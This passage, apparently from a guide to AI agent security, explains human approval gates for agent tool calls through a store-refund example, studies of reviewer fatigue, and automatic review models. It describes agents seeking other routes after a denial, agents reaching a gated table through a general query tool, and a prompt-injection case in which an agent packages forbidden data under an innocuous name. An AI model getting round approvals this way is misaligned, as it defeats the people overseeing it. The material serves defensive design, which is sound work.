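Narrow write tools barely limit the usefulness of an agent like the store's, because the business already knows which few changes it wants the agent to make. They limit coding agents far more, because much of a coding agent's work is running programs and commands that nobody could list beforehand. Without the shell, as in Gemini CLI's Plan mode, an agent can do much less damage, but it also can't run the tests for the code it is planning to change. A team that needs the shell has to limit the files, hosts and credentials the agent can reach.

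## Requiring human approval

A company may want its agent to prepare refunds but not issue them on its own. An approval gate is software between the agent and its tools that holds a tool call until a person allows or rejects it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classifies the ways people control agents and describes run-time approval as the only category that pauses the agent for a human decision.

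Four questions define a gate:

| Question | A possible answer for the store |
|---|---|
| Which calls pause? | every call to `issue_refund` |
| Who may approve them? | any supervisor |
| What does the approver see? | the order, its price, the refund amount and who asked |
| What software enforces the pause? | the host software, which attaches no credential until it has a valid approval |

Products usually settle the first question by separating reads from writes. According to Agenta's *Permissions*, a new agent on the company's platform reads freely but asks before it writes or sends anything. In *PegasusAI Studio*, approval also depends on where the agent writes. Agents may edit files in a researcher's project directories without asking, but they need approval to write anywhere else in the home directory, because writing there could change the agent's own permission settings.

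A system prompt that tells the model to ask first is not a gate, because the model can still call the tool without asking. Like any other check on the tool path, a gate on `issue_refund` fails if the agent can reach the refunds table another way, such as through `run_query` with the full account. A gate on `run_query` would close that route, but Mara would then have to wait for approval to count Monday's orders.

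### One refund from request to payment

Suppose the agent has only the tools `get_order` and `issue_refund`, and Mara asks for the 38-euro refund on order 4417. The pause and restart below work as they do in Agno, a framework for building agents. The expiry time and the check on changed arguments are additions to Agno's design.

1. **Proposal.** The model writes a call to `issue_refund` with the order number and the amount. The host software sees that this tool needs approval and pauses the run. The database has received nothing.

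2. **Request.** The software shows the supervisors the tool's name, its exact arguments and Mara's name.

3. **Decision.** A supervisor clicks "approve". The software identifies who clicked, checks that this person may approve refunds, and stores the approval with the arguments and an expiry time, say 30 minutes later.

4. **Second check.** Before running the call, the software compares it with the stored approval. If the amount is now 380 euros, or the 30 minutes have passed, the software asks again.

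5. **Execution.** The software marks the approval as used, attaches the agent's credential and sends the refund to the database. The run then continues with the result.

If the supervisor rejects the request, the model receives the rejection and continues. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents look for other ways to proceed after a denial. This is another reason to close every other route to the refunds table.

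Many products also let people approve calls in advance. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent called Work that asks before it changes anything in an external system. "Continue" approves one action, while "Always allow" approves the function for the whole session. If the store's agent offered "Always allow" for `issue_refund`, a person who chose it for a refund of 38 euros would also approve a refund of 38,000 euros later in the session. Session approvals are much narrower in summon, a program that runs Claude sessions in chat channels. Each one covers only a particular shell command or file path, although approval for a file path still covers later edits with different content.

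### Confirmation and authorization

In many products, the request in step 2 would go to Mara herself, and she would approve it because she wants the refund. Her approval would confirm that the agent understood her, and she could stop a refund that the agent proposed by mistake or because of an injected instruction. But her approval couldn't supply a permission that she doesn't have. The refund would go through, as before, because the service account is allowed to write to the refunds table.

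Let G(u) be the set of operations that user u cannot carry out through the agent until somebody else approves. What u can bring about alone is then

D(u) ∪ ((K ∩ T) \ G(u)).

With the two narrow tools, K ∩ T contains "read orders" and "write refunds". If Mara approves her own requests, G(Mara) is empty and she can still perform both operations. If a supervisor has to approve refunds, G(Mara) contains "write refunds", so she can only perform "read orders", which is also the only operation her own login allows.

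The gate keeps Mara within the store's rules only if the approver has the right to issue refunds. If anyone in #support could approve, Mara could ask Ben, a colleague with the same read-only login, and together they could issue as many refunds as they liked, although neither of them is allowed to issue any. A supervisor is allowed to issue refunds and could have added the same row directly, so a supervisor's approval creates no authority that the store had not already given to someone.

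The software therefore has to check that the person who clicks approve has permission. Claude Tag makes one such check in channels that include guests. Anthropic says of permission requests there, "If a guest clicks approve, nothing is granted." This stops guests from approving requests, but it does not establish whether an ordinary member who approves one could perform the action in the target system.

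Agno has separate settings for confirmation by the requester and approval by a designated person. In its example, a user may request a $10,000 refund but should not approve it. A tool can require both, so that the user confirms the request and an administrator then approves the amount. Another setting, "audit", only records the call and lets it proceed.

| Product or setting | Who decides | What approval means |
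|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with manual prompts | the developer using it | confirmation |
| Mistral's Work | the person using it | confirmation |
| Claude Tag, personal connections | the owner of the connection | confirmation |
| Agno, user confirmation | the requester | confirmation |
| Agno, admin approval | a designated approver | authorization, if the approver holds the right |

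Azure SRE Agent also belongs with the last row, because only an administrator can lend it permissions.

Confirmation is enough if the requester's own permissions already limit the agent. The search software company Elastic runs its agents' tools with the privileges of the current user or API key. Elastic warns in its documentation that asking for confirmation is no substitute for checking privileges. An agent may approve some actions automatically, and others never trigger a prompt. If the store's database worked this way, Mara could confirm the refund and the database would still reject it.

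### How carefully people review requests

Requiring approval adds no protection if the supervisor approves everything. Most of the evidence on how carefully people review comes from coding agents, where the developer who set the task also approves the commands. It therefore measures how carefully people confirm actions on their own tasks, and a separate supervisor who sees five refunds a week may review them more carefully.

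In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026, the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, which suggests that they read plans more closely, but they also have more reasons to disagree with a plan than with a command.

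A better test of human approval is to plant a bad request. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

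The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Developers protecting their own systems might stop more dangerous commands. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing the prompts. The decline over a session looks like fatigue, though people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Even if the true share of dangerous commands stopped were three times as high, more than half would still have got through.

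How well approval works also depends on what the prompt shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Because of an injected instruction, the agent saves the full invoice data in a file with an ordinary name and asks for approval to send it to the auditor. The request looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

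Hossain and colleagues gave such requests to 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four kinds of prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| the arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
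| the same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The fourth prompt showed, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Volunteers did slightly better with it than with the log, but with so few participants the difference could be due to chance. The volunteers caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, probably because reviewing was their whole task and half of the requests were bad. In real work, bad requests are rare and the reviewer is busy with something else.

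The statement of consequences in the study was always correct. In a separate test, the software that would have to produce such statements detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a reviewer who relied on the software would sometimes get no warning.

Commercial prompts may show much less. Gumloop, another agent platform, says that its approval cards show key details but not every argument, and advises people to review the context of the task as well. If the card for a refund left out the amount, the supervisor's approval would be nearly worthless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some cases in both groups. One prompt was for the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine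 but can run any code in that file.

Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, recruited through social media, referrals and the survey service Prolific. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

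Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful about approvals. Of those who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, but they give little support for training as the main remedy.

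In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners said that they stopped reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The study therefore cautions against treating repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust. For example, a product might learn that refunds are "always approved" when Mara's supervisors had approved them only because they were tired.

### Automatic approval

In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model reviews Claude Code's riskier actions in place of the user. The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so neither can persuade it to approve an action. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. In the March tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. Anthropic still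 recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Auto mode mainly checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorized it in the conversation. It can therefore replace a confirmation that nobody was reading, but not a supervisor's permission. Mara asked for the refund, so a reviewer without the store's list of who may issue refunds would have little reason to stop it. Software can compare the refund amount with a limit before a person sees the request, as ScopeGate does, so supervisors have fewer requests to read.

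### What gates cost

Agenta estimates that an approval in a chat takes a second, which is about right for a reflexive click. Hossain and colleagues measured 33 seconds for their best prompt. At that rate, 200 refunds a day would take the store's supervisors 110 minutes. If refunds of up to 50 euros went through automatically, the supervisors might see only a handful and would be more likely to read them.

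Requiring approval is more disruptive when nobody is there to give it. An automation that needs approval at six in the morning waits until somebody answers. Claude Code's auto mode normally prompts the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, but it ends the run if there is no interface for prompting them. The store could have its nightly job prepare a list of refunds for a supervisor to approve in the morning. By then a customer may have cancelled a claim or received the money another way, so the software would need to check each order again before paying. A list of 80 refunds with one "approve all" button would also bring back the problem of fatigue.

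Approval gates on writes do not restrict reads, which can disclose data. Agno lists database queries among the actions that need no approval and says that gates on reads slow people down "for no reason". This is reasonable if the person could have run the query anyway. In the store, an agent with `run_query`, the full account and a perfect gate on every write would still let Mara read the customers and refunds tables. Asking a supervisor to approve each lookup would make the agent tedious to use, so it is better to limit reads through the credential or Mara's own permissions.

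Claude Tag offers an optional review after the agent reads data through a member's personal connection and before it shares the results with the channel. Administrators on the Enterprise plan can make this review compulsory. The reviewer already had access to the data, so the review protects that person's data from the rest of the channel. It does not cover results from the channel's shared accounts.

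Many organisations have been removing approvals. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said that AI now decides and acts on its own in cases that would have needed a person's sign-off a year earlier, though their organisations may still require sign-off for other kinds of action. Roughly three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production system with nobody checking its work.

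If nobody approves an action beforehand, the organisation depends on finding mistakes afterwards. In the same survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Of the individual developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 20% reported logging or auditing their agents' actions. Approval gates can also help with auditing, because each decision creates a record. Agno advises keeping the record of who approved what, when and in what context for the life of the product, whereas detailed traces of the agent's steps typically last 30 to 120 days.

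### Permission for a single action

In the refund example, the service account always has permission to write to the refunds table, and only the gate prevents unapproved writes. If the gate has a bug, or the agent finds the account's key elsewhere, the agent can use the account's full permissions. A one-time grant avoids this by leaving the permission out of the agent's normal credential and adding it only after approval.

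hoop.dev, which sells access-control software, describes a version based on OAuth. The agent works with a token that has minimal permissions. When it needs to do something sensitive, the authorization server asks a person to approve that action. The server then issues a second, short-lived credential that works once and only for that action, and the target system checks both credentials before it proceeds. For the refund, K would contain only "read orders" until a supervisor approved, and would then briefly include a refund of 38 euros on order 4417. The target system has to understand such a narrow credential, which an ordinary database account does not provide.

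In June 2026, Anthropic announced plans for "just-in-time credential grants" in Claude Tag, which would let a user approve one sensitive action without permanently expanding what the agent can do. Anthropic's current documentation does not describe such grants for a channel's shared accounts.

Two existing features look similar to this approval requirement. Since September 24, a member can let Claude use their personal connection for one request in a channel, but this uses access the member already has, and the member can save the choice for later requests. An administrator must approve a credential a colleague submits through a set-up link, but the credential then stays active until someone removes it.

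Anthropic's announcement says that "a user" could approve the action, but does not specify which user. If any member of the channel could approve it, Mara could ask for a refund in #support and then give Claude permission to issue it. The permission would expire after one refund, but she could approve the next one as well.
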